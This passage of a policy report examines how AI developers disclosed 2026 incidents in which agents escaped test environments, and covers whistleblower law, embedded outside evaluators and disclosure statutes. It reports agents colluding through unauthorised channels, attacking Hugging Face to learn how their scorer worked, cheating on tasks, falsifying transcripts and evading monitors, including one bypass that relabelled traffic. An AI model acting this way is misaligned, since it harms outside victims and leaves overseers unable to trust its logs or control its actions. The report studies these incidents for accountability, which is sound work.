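OpenAI (2026) called its first announcement, on 21 July, preliminary and promised more details once its investigation was complete. It then released them in stages over five weeks. By 24 July it faced demands to say more, according to Forlini (2026) in *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*. An update on 28 July disclosed that agents had accessed four accounts on four other services, and "a few" more in other evaluations. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, contrasted this short update with Hugging Face's detailed account. OpenAI then gave a conference talk in early August and later published the technical report, which is 37 pages long according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

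The first announcement didn't mention the alerts of 27 June and 5 July or the activity in May, which the public learned about 36 days later. OpenAI also disclosed in August that its agents had used other people's exposed credentials to create a repository on Hugging Face on 26 May. The company has found no evidence that that incident was connected to the July attack.

A developer has good reasons to investigate before it publishes. Early accounts are often wrong. On 21 July, for example, OpenAI described one of the models involved as "pre-release", and a week later clarified that it had never intended to release that model. Publishing a software flaw before it is fixed would also help attackers. OpenAI reported one such flaw privately to the software's maker, JFrog, on 6 July, a day after it discovered the takeover.

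OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave a similar explanation in September. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic Investigate Tens Of Thousands Of AI Incidents* quotes him as saying that disclosure had "not been as fast as we would have liked". The company was trying to balance transparency with the need to understand petabytes (millions of gigabytes) of activity logs and to work with the affected organisations. That explanation is believable and justifies a late final report, but it is a weaker reason for delaying a short notice to victims, who can start checking their systems long before the developer understands everything.

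The Australian case is the hardest to excuse on these grounds. *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security incidents*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that agents accessed both public and non-public files through the portal, and that OpenAI took 84 days to notify Services Australia, the agency that runs it. If OpenAI found the breach only through the log review that followed the Hugging Face attack, ignorance would explain at least the 32 days up to 20 July. OpenAI would have spent the other 52 finding the breach, confirming it and telling the agency. But if its staff noticed the breach in June, ignorance explains very little of the delay.

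Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026) cites a Reuters report that OpenAI was already investigating additional escapes by 31 July. It isn't clear whether the Australian breach was one of them. The Australian government also waited before telling its citizens. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced the breach two weeks after OpenAI's notice.

OpenAI can disclose faster. On 20 September, another of its agents got around network restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. According to Tom's Hardware, an alert sounded within 15 minutes, but an automatic shutdown failed and the training run continued for another two and a half hours. OpenAI published an account within about a week, even though the failure was embarrassing. It had fewer logs to search this time, and it was under far more pressure by then.

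### When the company knew and said nothing

The German website is the case in the table closest to deliberate silence. In a letter to Altman on 9 September, Senator Blumenthal (2026) wrote that researchers had found nearly 20,000 posts on the site by agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's. The agents had used the site for weeks to communicate with each other. The researchers suggested that OpenAI had learned of this by June and had cut off the agents' access.

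If they are right, OpenAI knew about the site for more than two months before the public did and left it out of its July announcements. The evidence is only suggestive. Someone who understood what was happening could have blocked access deliberately, but the block could also have come from a routine filter change or from a junior engineer who fixed a problem and told nobody. Blumenthal asked OpenAI when it had learned that its agents were using outside sites and why it hadn't disclosed this.

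Google's case is harder to classify. The company confirmed an incident from May only after a press report in September. It may have hoped to keep the incident quiet, but it could also have discovered it late or been preparing an announcement when the story appeared. Without the date on which Google found out, all three explanations remain possible, and the same is true of Meta.

There is clear evidence that OpenAI stayed silent about an older incident. In early 2023, a hacker got into the company's internal messaging system and copied details of employees' discussions about its technology. Executives told staff and the board that April but didn't tell the public or the FBI. Their reasons were that the hacker hadn't taken information about customers or partners, and that they believed he was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. The New York Times revealed the breach in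 July 2024, citing two people familiar with it. The date of discovery, the decision and the reasons are all known because insiders talked.

A developer could remove much of this doubt, without helping attackers or competitors, by publishing the dates when an employee first noticed each incident and when managers did.

### Tens of thousands of incidents

*Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (Mills, 2026) reported on 26 September that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining far more cases than the public knew about. Mills's unnamed sources described models taking steps that an outside evaluator would consider problematic, including escaping test environments, hijacking websites and trying to avoid monitoring. The sources expected the number of cases to grow.

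The number is alarming but hard to interpret by itself, because it combines very different events. It includes both failed and successful attempts, and most had caused no known harm outside the companies. Some came from tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. For example, Anthropic had disclosed that Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its test environment in 1.5% of runs in an experiment where escaping was the only way to complete the task.

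Developers carry out hundreds of thousands of test runs or more. At a rate of 1.5%, a million runs would produce 15,000 incidents even if nothing happened outside the laboratory. If one in a thousand incidents affected a real outside system, 30,000 incidents would include 30 that somebody else urgently needed to know about. The companies could be much more informative than "tens of thousands" by publishing the total number of runs, the number of incidents in which an agent reached a system it had no permission to use, and the number of victims they had notified.

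Altman has called the Hugging Face incident the most severe OpenAI has seen, and some at the company regard it as a one-off caused by unusual testing. Other executives and safety researchers told Mills they doubted companies could prevent all such behaviour. A breakdown of incidents by severity would help show which group is right.

### What Congress asked for and what it received

Within weeks, the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of a House cybersecurity subcommittee requested a briefing from OpenAI to learn, among other things, why it had not identified the activity sooner (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, *Ogles and Ramirez Request Briefing from OpenAI Following Serious AI Security Incident*, 2026).

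The most detailed requests came on 10 August, when Democrats led by Representatives Greg Casar and Doris Matsui wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic. Business Standard's *US House Democrats seek answers from OpenAI, Anthropic over rogue AI agents* reports 29 signatories on the letter to OpenAI and 22 on the one to Anthropic. Rep. Greg Casar (2026) and his colleagues asked OpenAI to publish the incident logs and answer 23 questions by 24 August. They asked how often its models had acted outside their permissions in the past year, and how many of those events OpenAI had disclosed to a government, a victim or the public. They also asked for its internal rules on when staff must report an incident to leaders and outsiders.

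The second letter asked why Anthropic's evaluation partner had failed to detect the intrusions and when the company could have stopped them, according to Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Demand for Information from Anthropic About Security Incidents* (2026). MeriTalk's *House Democrats Urge Johnson to Hold Hearings With AI CEOs* reports that on the same day, 19 House members asked Speaker Mike Johnson to arrange hearings with both chief executives.

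OpenAI replied on 31 August, a week late. According to Casar's follow-up letter (2026), the company referred him to its conference talk and blog post, technical reports by Hugging Face and JFrog, and an assessment by the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research, who had studied only part of the period. Casar called the reply insufficient. The table lists his main complaints.

| What was missing from OpenAI's reply, according to Casar | Possible reason to keep it private |
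|---|---|
| The logs | They may contain working attack methods and other people's credentials |
| The number of times models had reached the internet without permission | None that is obvious |
| The number of times models had acted outside their permissions in the past year, and how many cases OpenAI had disclosed | None that is obvious |
| Whether earlier tests had run with monitoring disconnected | Specific weaknesses might help an attacker, but a yes or no would not |
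| How OpenAI had classified the models' level of danger, and when | None that is obvious |
| Whether it had told law enforcement or any government agency | An active investigation might require silence |
| What had happened to the stolen credentials and data | The victims' privacy |

Casar asked for public release of the logs, which goes too far for the reasons in the table, but OpenAI could offer them privately to a congressional committee. He also wrote that evaluations continued after the alerts on 27 June and 5 July, but OpenAI's dates imply that it halted its cyber tests for a day or two after the second. His complaint about the missing counts is much stronger, because the reply's footnote mentioned earlier activity in May and June but gave no number.

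In *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026), Rep. Greg Casar also complained that Anthropic had withheld its logs and had not fully answered most of the questions. It had not told him how often its internal models had acted outside their permitted environment in the past year, whether it had disclosed those events to anyone, or which internal systems a compromised model could reach. He gave both companies until 15 September to respond.

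The Australian breach shows why the counts mattered. OpenAI told Services Australia about the breach ten days after its 31 August reply to Casar. Either OpenAI had not yet found the breach when it replied, or it knew and didn't tell him. A dated list of incidents, even without the victims' names, would have shown which was true.

In September, Senator Blumenthal asked OpenAI for a list of every escape and every website its agents had used to coordinate, and asked when the board's safety committee had learned of the breaches. On 10 September, Republican Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation, and Democrat Chris Van Hollen asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies access to information about its models. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) quotes OpenAI's response, which again cited the investigation and report it had already completed.

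A company can safely give a partial answer to most of these letters. Casar and his co-signers belong to the minority party in the House, so they can't compel OpenAI to produce a document. Hawley leads a Senate subcommittee, which gives his questions more weight. The Alabama attorney general went further and subpoenaed OpenAI in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Refusing a subpoena carries legal penalties. In Bovens's terms, most of the congressional forums could ask questions and pass judgement but had little power to impose consequences.

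### Non-disparagement agreements at OpenAI

An outside victim of an incident can raise the alarm, as Hugging Face did. But when an agent misbehaves only inside the developer's network, employees may be the only people who know, so it matters a great deal what they can safely say.

Nearly all technology companies require confidentiality agreements, which protect secrets. A non-disparagement agreement goes further and forbids criticism even when it reveals no secret. In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign one that had no end date and barred them from mentioning that it existed. Those who refused could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company that they had already earned. Because the company's value was rising quickly, this equity could be most of a person's wealth. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in 2024 and declined to sign, estimated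 that his equity made up about 85% of his family's net worth.

Altman responded that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he had not known about the provision, and that he was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents that contained the provision and his signature. This doesn't prove that he knew, since he may have signed without reading every clause. But even if OpenAI never used the provision, the threat of losing equity could still have discouraged former employees from speaking. Within days, OpenAI told them that it would not cancel their vested equity, and released them from the non-disparagement terms unless those terms bound both sides.

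Like OpenAI, Anthropic had included such terms in some severance agreements, as one of its co-founders, Sam McCandlish, acknowledged in July 2024. He said that Anthropic was removing the terms and would not enforce them against anyone who wanted to raise safety concerns.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven had worked at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. The signatories argued that AI companies have strong financial incentives to avoid oversight, and that ordinary whistleblower laws offer too little help because they focus on illegal conduct, when much of what worried the signatories was not yet illegal.

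They asked companies to accept four principles:

- no agreement that forbids criticism over risks, and no financial retaliation for it
- an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a qualified independent organisation
- freedom for current and former staff to discuss risks publicly, as long as they protect trade secrets
- no retaliation against someone who reveals confidential information about risks after other channels have failed

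The last principle is the most contentious. An employee who is wrong about a danger could reveal valuable research or a real security weakness, and the company couldn't take the information back. The signatories tried to limit that risk by making public disclosure a last resort. That gives a company a reason to build an internal channel that works, since the principle wouldn't allow employees to go public while it did. But the principle doesn't specify who decides that a channel has failed. Employees would have little protection if the company decided, but letting each employee decide would mean the company couldn't rely on confidentiality.

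That same summer, whistleblowers asked the US Securities and Exchange Commission to investigate whether OpenAI's agreements had illegally discouraged staff from talking to regulators. OpenAI replied that its policies protected such disclosures and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms.

### Legal protection since 2024

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026, made some of these demands law. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) explains that a frontier developer may not retaliate against a covered employee who discloses information about catastrophic risks or breaches of the Act. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue and ask a court for an immediate order to stop it. Developers must also tell covered employees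 about these rights and set up an internal channel for reports.

The protection is narrow, covering only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Suppose two OpenAI employees had noticed the message board in May, one on a safety team and the other maintaining storage software. The safety employee would probably be covered, but the storage employee probably would not, even though they might well be the first to see the strange files. California's general whistleblower law would still protect the storage employee for reporting a violation of the law, but not for reporting a danger that broke no law.

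The Act also protects disclosures to the state's attorney general, federal authorities and people inside the company who can deal with the problem. It doesn't protect disclosures to journalists in the same way, so it would give little help to most of the insiders behind the news reports of 2026.

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a broader federal proposal, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, in May 2025 with support from both parties. It would cover contractors as well as employees, and protect reports of serious dangers to public safety even if the company had broken no law. A company could not make workers sign these rights away. Someone who lost a job could complain to the Department of Labor and, if it didn't decide in time, go to court. Reuters reported in August 2026 that lawmakers' various AI proposals had not yet moved forward.

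### How much insiders revealed in 2026

Victims, governments, outside researchers and the developers themselves, rather than insiders, revealed most of the named incidents in the table above. Only Google's became public through a press report, which may not have relied on staff. Insiders contributed more to what is known about the scale of the problem, the response inside the companies and, earlier in the year, the military's use of Claude.

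Some of the critics' claims have held up better than others. The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) cited a 24 July Reuters report in which sources said OpenAI did not notice the attack for a week. Blumenthal quoted an OpenAI employee who told Time that "related incidents have been happening for a while". Casar's letters refer to another Reuters report, on monitoring systems that had been disconnected.

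| Claim in the press | Later confirmation |
|---|---|
| OpenAI didn't notice the Hugging Face attack for a week | Strong. OpenAI's own dates put about a week between the attack and the discovery |
| Related incidents had been happening inside OpenAI for a while | Partial. OpenAI described unauthorised internet access in May and June |
| Monitoring had been disconnected in earlier tests | None by 2 September, when Casar wrote that OpenAI had neither confirmed nor denied it |
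| OpenAI and Anthropic were examining tens of thousands of incidents | No official count, although published test rates make the number plausible |
| Many employees thought the strongest unreleased models unsafe to release | Neither company disputed that the debate was taking place |

The first claim is the most useful example because it was specific, it involved dates in OpenAI's own records, and OpenAI's report supported it a month later. The claim of "tens of thousands of incidents" is much harder to confirm or refute, because the sources didn't define an incident precisely. An anonymous insider can still make a claim easier to check by giving a date, a document or the name of a test.

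Anonymity also prevents legislators from questioning a source. Repeated coverage can make the evidence look stronger than it is. Tom's Hardware, Digital Trends and Asianet Newsable all covered the tens of thousands of incidents, but they relied on Mills's article, so they add no independent support.

Some employees speak under their own names. On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic, said publicly that he was resigning from Anthropic because both companies cared more about beating their competitors than about safety. By August, more than 1,100 technology workers had signed a letter urging the US government to support international tools for managing the pace of AI development. Signing was less risky for Anthropic's staff than most criticism would be, because their chief executive, Dario Amodei, had also signed.

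Named critics are easier to question, but they usually offer opinions about a company's priorities rather than unpublished facts about an incident. Confidentiality agreements still cover those facts, and a researcher who reveals them may be sued or struggle to find another job in a small industry. So the people with the most useful evidence have the strongest reasons to remain anonymous. A congressional committee could help by taking testimony in private, checking it against company records and publishing what it could confirm. It would need the power to demand those records, which most of the members who wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 did not have.

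## What outside evaluators may see and publish

Most legislators can't demand a developer's records, but a developer can choose to give outsiders access. Third-party evaluators have tested models before release for several years, and in 2026 a few began working inside the companies' offices. How much they can tell the public depends on what they see and on the terms they accept for access.

### Levels of access

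| Access | What an evaluator can establish | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | How the released product behaves | What the model can do without its safeguards; anything about unreleased models |
| Early access to a model | Whether the model shows a dangerous ability before customers get it | How the company's own staff use it |
| Access without safeguards | What the model could do for someone who got around its refusals | Whether the company's monitoring would catch misuse |
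| Internal documents and staff | Whether the company's evidence supports its safety claims | Whether the documents are complete and match daily practice |
| Continuing presence inside the company | How safeguards work in the real systems, and whether repairs last | Whatever the agreement excludes |

Anyone with an account can test a released model and publish the results without asking the developer. An evaluator with early access can also warn the developer before release. METR published summaries of such tests for GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and Claude Opus 5.5 in September.

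Developers sometimes give evaluators access to a helpful-only version of a model. They may also let evaluators read the model's raw reasoning, as Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI did when METR tested their internal models for its Frontier Risk Report in 2026.

Documents and interviews let an evaluator examine the company's argument as well as its model. When METR reviewed Anthropic's 2025 report on the risk of sabotage by its models, it had access to internal materials, written answers and interviews with key employees. METR (2026) later reviewed an unredacted copy of the report on Claude Opus 4.6. A reviewer with this access can notice that a conclusion doesn't follow from the evidence, but may miss evidence that the company never wrote down.

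*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes the deepest level of access, which gives evaluators much the same access to systems, staff and documents as an employee has, usually on site. In an early trial in March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat the software that monitors Anthropic's internal agents. The monitors covered only traffic labelled as coming from Claude Code, so an agent could avoid them by changing a single setting to relabel its traffic. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, and a test over the internet would almost certainly have missed it. An evaluator who stays can also check months later whether the repair still works.

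A deeper level of access doesn't always include the shallower ones. METR's staff later worked inside OpenAI's offices but couldn't ask the main model they were investigating any questions.

### Time, confidentiality and the right to publish

Evaluators often get limited access, information and time, according to Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026). Lack of time weakens reassuring results more than alarming ones, because an evaluator who finds no dangerous ability in two days might have found one in two weeks.

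Evaluators usually sign confidentiality agreements. Developers have good reason to ask for them, partly because hackers target evaluators. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and later probed its systems, though METR believed they had reached nothing sensitive.

Confidentiality becomes a problem for the public when it covers unwelcome conclusions. Some agreements require the developer's approval before an evaluator publishes anything. Others let the developer remove confidential details but not block the report. For the Frontier Risk Report, the companies decided which non-public evidence METR could disclose but had no editorial control. Charnock and colleagues note in their paper on embedded assessments that METR still removed some supporting context without marking each omission.

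If companies can block publication, the published record can mislead readers even when every report in it is honest. Suppose evaluators review ten companies and find serious problems at four, and three of those four block publication. The public sees seven reviews, one of which reports serious problems, and concludes that about 14% of companies have them, when the share among the ten reviewed is 40%.

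Developers also choose who evaluates them, so an evaluator known for harsh reports may not get another contract. METR takes no payment from companies for its assessments, which removes one pressure, but it still needs their permission to do its work.

Independent researchers avoid these contracts but can lose their accounts. Someone testing whether a chatbot will help with a crime has to send much the same messages as someone who wants the help, so a company's misuse filters may ban both. In 2024, Longpre and colleagues proposed a legal "safe harbour" to protect good-faith researchers from legal reprisals and a technical one to protect them from account suspensions.

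It is hard to decide who counts as acting in good faith. If a company promised never to ban anyone who claimed to be a researcher, attackers could avoid bans by making that claim. The company could instead protect people who follow published rules, such as testing only their own accounts and reporting dangerous findings privately first. The US cybersecurity agency CISA already recommends something similar for people who look for software flaws. Charnock and colleagues suggest putting a safe harbour into embedded evaluators' contracts. That would help invited evaluators, but researchers without a contract need a policy that covers everyone.

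### What companies' frameworks promise

Companies could commit to outside review in their safety frameworks, but most leave themselves free not to. Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria covering how each company identifies, analyses, treats and governs risk. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best practice in the group on every criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could close much of the gap by adopting practices already in use within the group.

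Independent oversight was among the weakest areas. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors, and many used phrases such as "as appropriate" for important decisions. Charnock and colleagues quote the same wording from 2026 passages on outside evaluation. Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's frameworks both provide for outside evaluations "as appropriate", and OpenAI's 2025 framework provides for them "when available and feasible". None of these passages obliges the company to let an evaluator publish its findings. Anthropic has since accepted that obligation in its agreement with METR, described below, but with a right to redact.

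### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the conditions of its work at OpenAI that summer in unusual detail, showing how access and terms affect a published review. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research spent six days on OpenAI's premises and used about $400,000 worth of free credits to run the company's models.

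OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions. Six concerned which models took part in the attack, what instructions the agents had, what they did and why, and whether they cooperated or hid their actions. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the hacking test itself had contributed to the misbehaviour. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the quality of its investigation, its planned repairs, and the agents' behaviour before 26 June or after 13 July. METR therefore couldn't tell legislators why OpenAI had failed to act on earlier warnings.

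#### What the investigators could see

OpenAI at first provided about 285 transcripts of agents' runs, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR pointed out that this left gaps. OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit but invited the team back twice, and on the last visit it supplied more transcripts, bringing the total to about 1,300. METR then traced a random sample of 100 messages to the agents that had sent them, and estimated that its transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant messages. If the work had ended on the original schedule, the team would have seen roughly a fifth of the transcripts it eventually received.

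According to The Decoder, METR believes a thorough investigation requires full transcripts, staff interviews, and access to run every model involved and search the training data. At OpenAI, METR got the transcripts and spoke to nine researchers in some depth. It couldn't run the main model, which OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted after the incident, and the agreement didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training.

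The transcripts were also too long for three people to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that about 5% of the agents in the attack were running. METR caught its analysis agents making errors and concedes that it can't rule out that they lied. This is a serious limit, though not one OpenAI imposed, because a reader who trusts METR also has to trust a model involved in the incident.

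#### Who reviewed the text

OpenAI could redact any non-public information except a general description of the investigation's scope and terms. METR's private report had included more than 100 direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed METR to publish only 30, so METR paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed some figures and some background on how the main model had been trained and used. The background would have been more useful to readers than the figures, because it might have let them judge whether similar models were likely to behave the same way.

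METR also changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. It states on the first page that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions. This is much better than silent deletion, but only METR and OpenAI can check it. METR admits it knew that its report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this influenced some of its drafting and editing decisions, but it stands by its conclusions. Few reviewers are so frank about this pressure, which any evaluator that depended on voluntary access would face.

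#### What METR added

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published the same day, describes models that communicated through unauthorised channels, exploited flaws in shared infrastructure and reached the internet. METR reports the scale of the cooperation and the agents' reasons for it. About 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack.

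Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, so they looked for a way to cheat. They soon worked out how to generate the "flags" that served as proof of success. But they thought the automated scorer would read their transcripts and check how they had obtained the flags, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI had not turned on such a check.

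At least 20% of the agents in METR's sample showed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, and about 7% of the transcripts contained falsified entries, in which an agent appeared to run one command while running another. The falsifications METR found were small and obvious tests. But developers and outside investigators rely on these transcripts, so an agent that learned to falsify them well could mislead both.

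OpenAI drew partly on METR's work for its own report, so readers can't tell from the published texts exactly how much the public would have learned without METR. METR did not verify OpenAI's report. It didn't see the report before publication, and checking it wasn't part of the agreement.

### Anthropic's embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Amodei promised to give outside evaluators continuing access to Anthropic, with desks, company laptops and permissions comparable to those of its own risk-assessment teams. Altman then promised employee-like access at OpenAI. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support, according to Charnock and colleagues, but this falls short of a commitment.

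Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic would pay Accenture for the work and that the two already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture may do competent work, but it could lose a valuable partnership by writing a damaging report.

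On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six employees of METR, an outside evaluator, had company hardware, office space and access roughly equal to that of its own risk-assessment teams (Reuters, *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*). They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that METR may state publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material.

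These are much stronger publication rights than METR had at OpenAI in August, but they don't apply to every evaluator. Anthropic sorts evaluators into three tiers. Those in the lowest tier, including the biosecurity group SecureBio, still need approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can dispute. METR was the only evaluator in the top tier when Anthropic made the announcement. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers published, and a source said Anthropic had recently become more open.

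Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, in which examiners work permanently inside the largest banks. The working arrangements are similar, but a bank can't choose its examiners or make them leave, whereas Anthropic chose METR voluntarily.

### OpenAI's pilots

OpenAI's progress has been more mixed. In the autumn it fired three employees, saying they had broken its rules on "accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them said they believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this. Outsiders can't tell who is right. But employees who think they could be fired for talking to an evaluator will say less, and evaluators inside a company depend on what employees tell them.

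OpenAI continued to admit outside evaluators. On 22 October, METR published the results of a three-week test of OpenAI's internal monitoring, in which a METR employee and a Redwood employee found several new weaknesses. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. The table gives the terms of these agreements as relayed by thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Evaluator | Subject | Main limits |
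|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developer without being noticed | Four months; restrictions on publishing what employees say |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | A single run, which is less than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results about internal-only models |
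| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly for the use of OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo can publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a week. If Apollo finds no log of it and OpenAI won't confirm it, Apollo can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how that limits its conclusions, but it can't report what the engineer said. The rule protects OpenAI from false rumours, but it also gives the company a good deal of control over the evidence an evaluator would most expect to get by talking to staff. However, OpenAI can't demand that Apollo redact a finding simply because it is unfavourable, which is an improvement on OpenAI's August terms with METR.

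thezvi argues that these agreements fall short of Altman's promise, because the evaluators work on short pilots, have no access to the company's internal messages and can speak only to some of its staff. None of the four is checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. That criticism seems right about the agreements as they stand. OpenAI calls them a first phase, and it plans a second, broader assessment with Transluce in early 2027. By late November, then, Anthropic had given employee-like access to one evaluator, and OpenAI had admitted more organisations on narrower terms.

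### How much an evaluator should publish

Charnock and colleagues set out four options for what the public learns about an embedded assessment:

- nothing, not even that it took place
- a statement naming the developer, the purpose and the dates
- a summary of the findings, the access the evaluator had, the limitations and the recommendations
- a detailed report that adds the methods, the evidence and the unresolved questions

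A bare statement that an evaluation took place may mislead readers, because a company can cite it as a sign of good safety practice even if the evaluator found serious faults. Summaries take less work to prepare than full reports and are easier to clear of secrets, but readers can't judge from them whether the evidence supports the conclusions.

Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed reports at least every three months. The developer would have narrow redaction rights, and the evaluator would keep editorial control and state whether any redaction affected its conclusions. The developer would then publish which recommendations it accepted and how it was carrying them out. Charnock and colleagues also mention an "exit clause" that would let a developer block the findings and disclose only the purpose and dates. The clause might persuade a nervous company to take part in a first trial, but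 as a permanent rule it would produce the misleading selection of reports described earlier.

Developers are right that outside reviewers would lose access if they published everything they saw. No company will show its monitoring code to someone who intends to publish it. Confidential reviews can also protect the public directly, because a flaw that METR finds and Anthropic fixes is gone whether or not anyone reads about it. But they do less for accountability, because a company faces few consequences if nobody else learns what the reviewers found.

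The public also has to trust a reviewer whose work it can't check. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, for example, METR says that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied heavily on non-public evidence, some of which METR had seen, and that METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave this evidence out. Readers can't assess that either, but they would have better grounds for trust if a second evaluator, with different funding, could examine the same evidence and say whether it agreed.

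Readers also need to know how thorough a review was. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and colleagues, 2026) proposes four "AI Assurance Levels", which range from time-limited audits to continuous verification designed to withstand deception. A common scale would make it harder for a company to present a short test of one model as an audit of the whole organisation. It would work only if the auditor assigned the level and could say publicly when the company had refused the access that a higher level required.

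Some evidence will remain too dangerous to publish at any level. For the most serious unresolved concerns, Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators send a largely unredacted report to a government body. Under a voluntary arrangement, however, the evaluator can do this only if the developer has agreed in advance or the law protects the disclosure.

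## What the law makes developers disclose, and to whom

An outside evaluator sees only what its agreement with a developer allows, but a law can require disclosure without the developer's consent. The European Union has required some disclosure from developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, California has done so since January 2026, and New York and Illinois have passed laws of their own. Much of the required information goes only to officials.

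### The laws compared

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and its Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
| Who has to comply | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | Much the same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Developers of general-purpose models on the EU market; safety duties normally start above 10^25 operations |
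| Main trigger | Giving a third party a new model to use | The same | Placing a model on the EU market |
| Public | Safety framework; transparency report for each new model | The same | Summary of training data; sometimes short versions of safety documents |
| Officials only | Summaries of risk from internal use; incident reports within 15 days | Similar summaries; incident reports within 72 hours; registration | Technical documentation on request; full safety framework and model reports; serious incidents |
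| Permitted redactions | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security | Similar | Commercially sensitive details and anything that would weaken safeguards |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The EU's voluntary Code of Practice explains how developers can meet their duties under the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that they do.

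Illinois has enacted a similar law, SB 315. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups it with the California and New York laws as legislation on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Illinois will also require annual audits from 2028, which could be an important addition because the other two states rely on each company's account of its own safety. How much the public learns from the audits will depend on who chooses the auditors and how much they can publish.

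### California's SB 53, step by step

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting those used in any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A developer with 10,000 chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, would take almost four months to reach that threshold.

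A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts to train such a model. It is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Only large developers have to publish a safety framework, report on internal use or face the Act's fines. A company that had raised billions from investors but sold nothing would be exempt from all three, even if its staff used a very capable model every day.

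It is also hard for outsiders to check which models are above the compute threshold, because only two of the 13 companies in the 2025 transparency index disclosed their training compute. The state's Department of Technology has until 1 January 2027 to recommend any changes to these definitions, and it must consider whether outsiders can verify them.

#### The public documents

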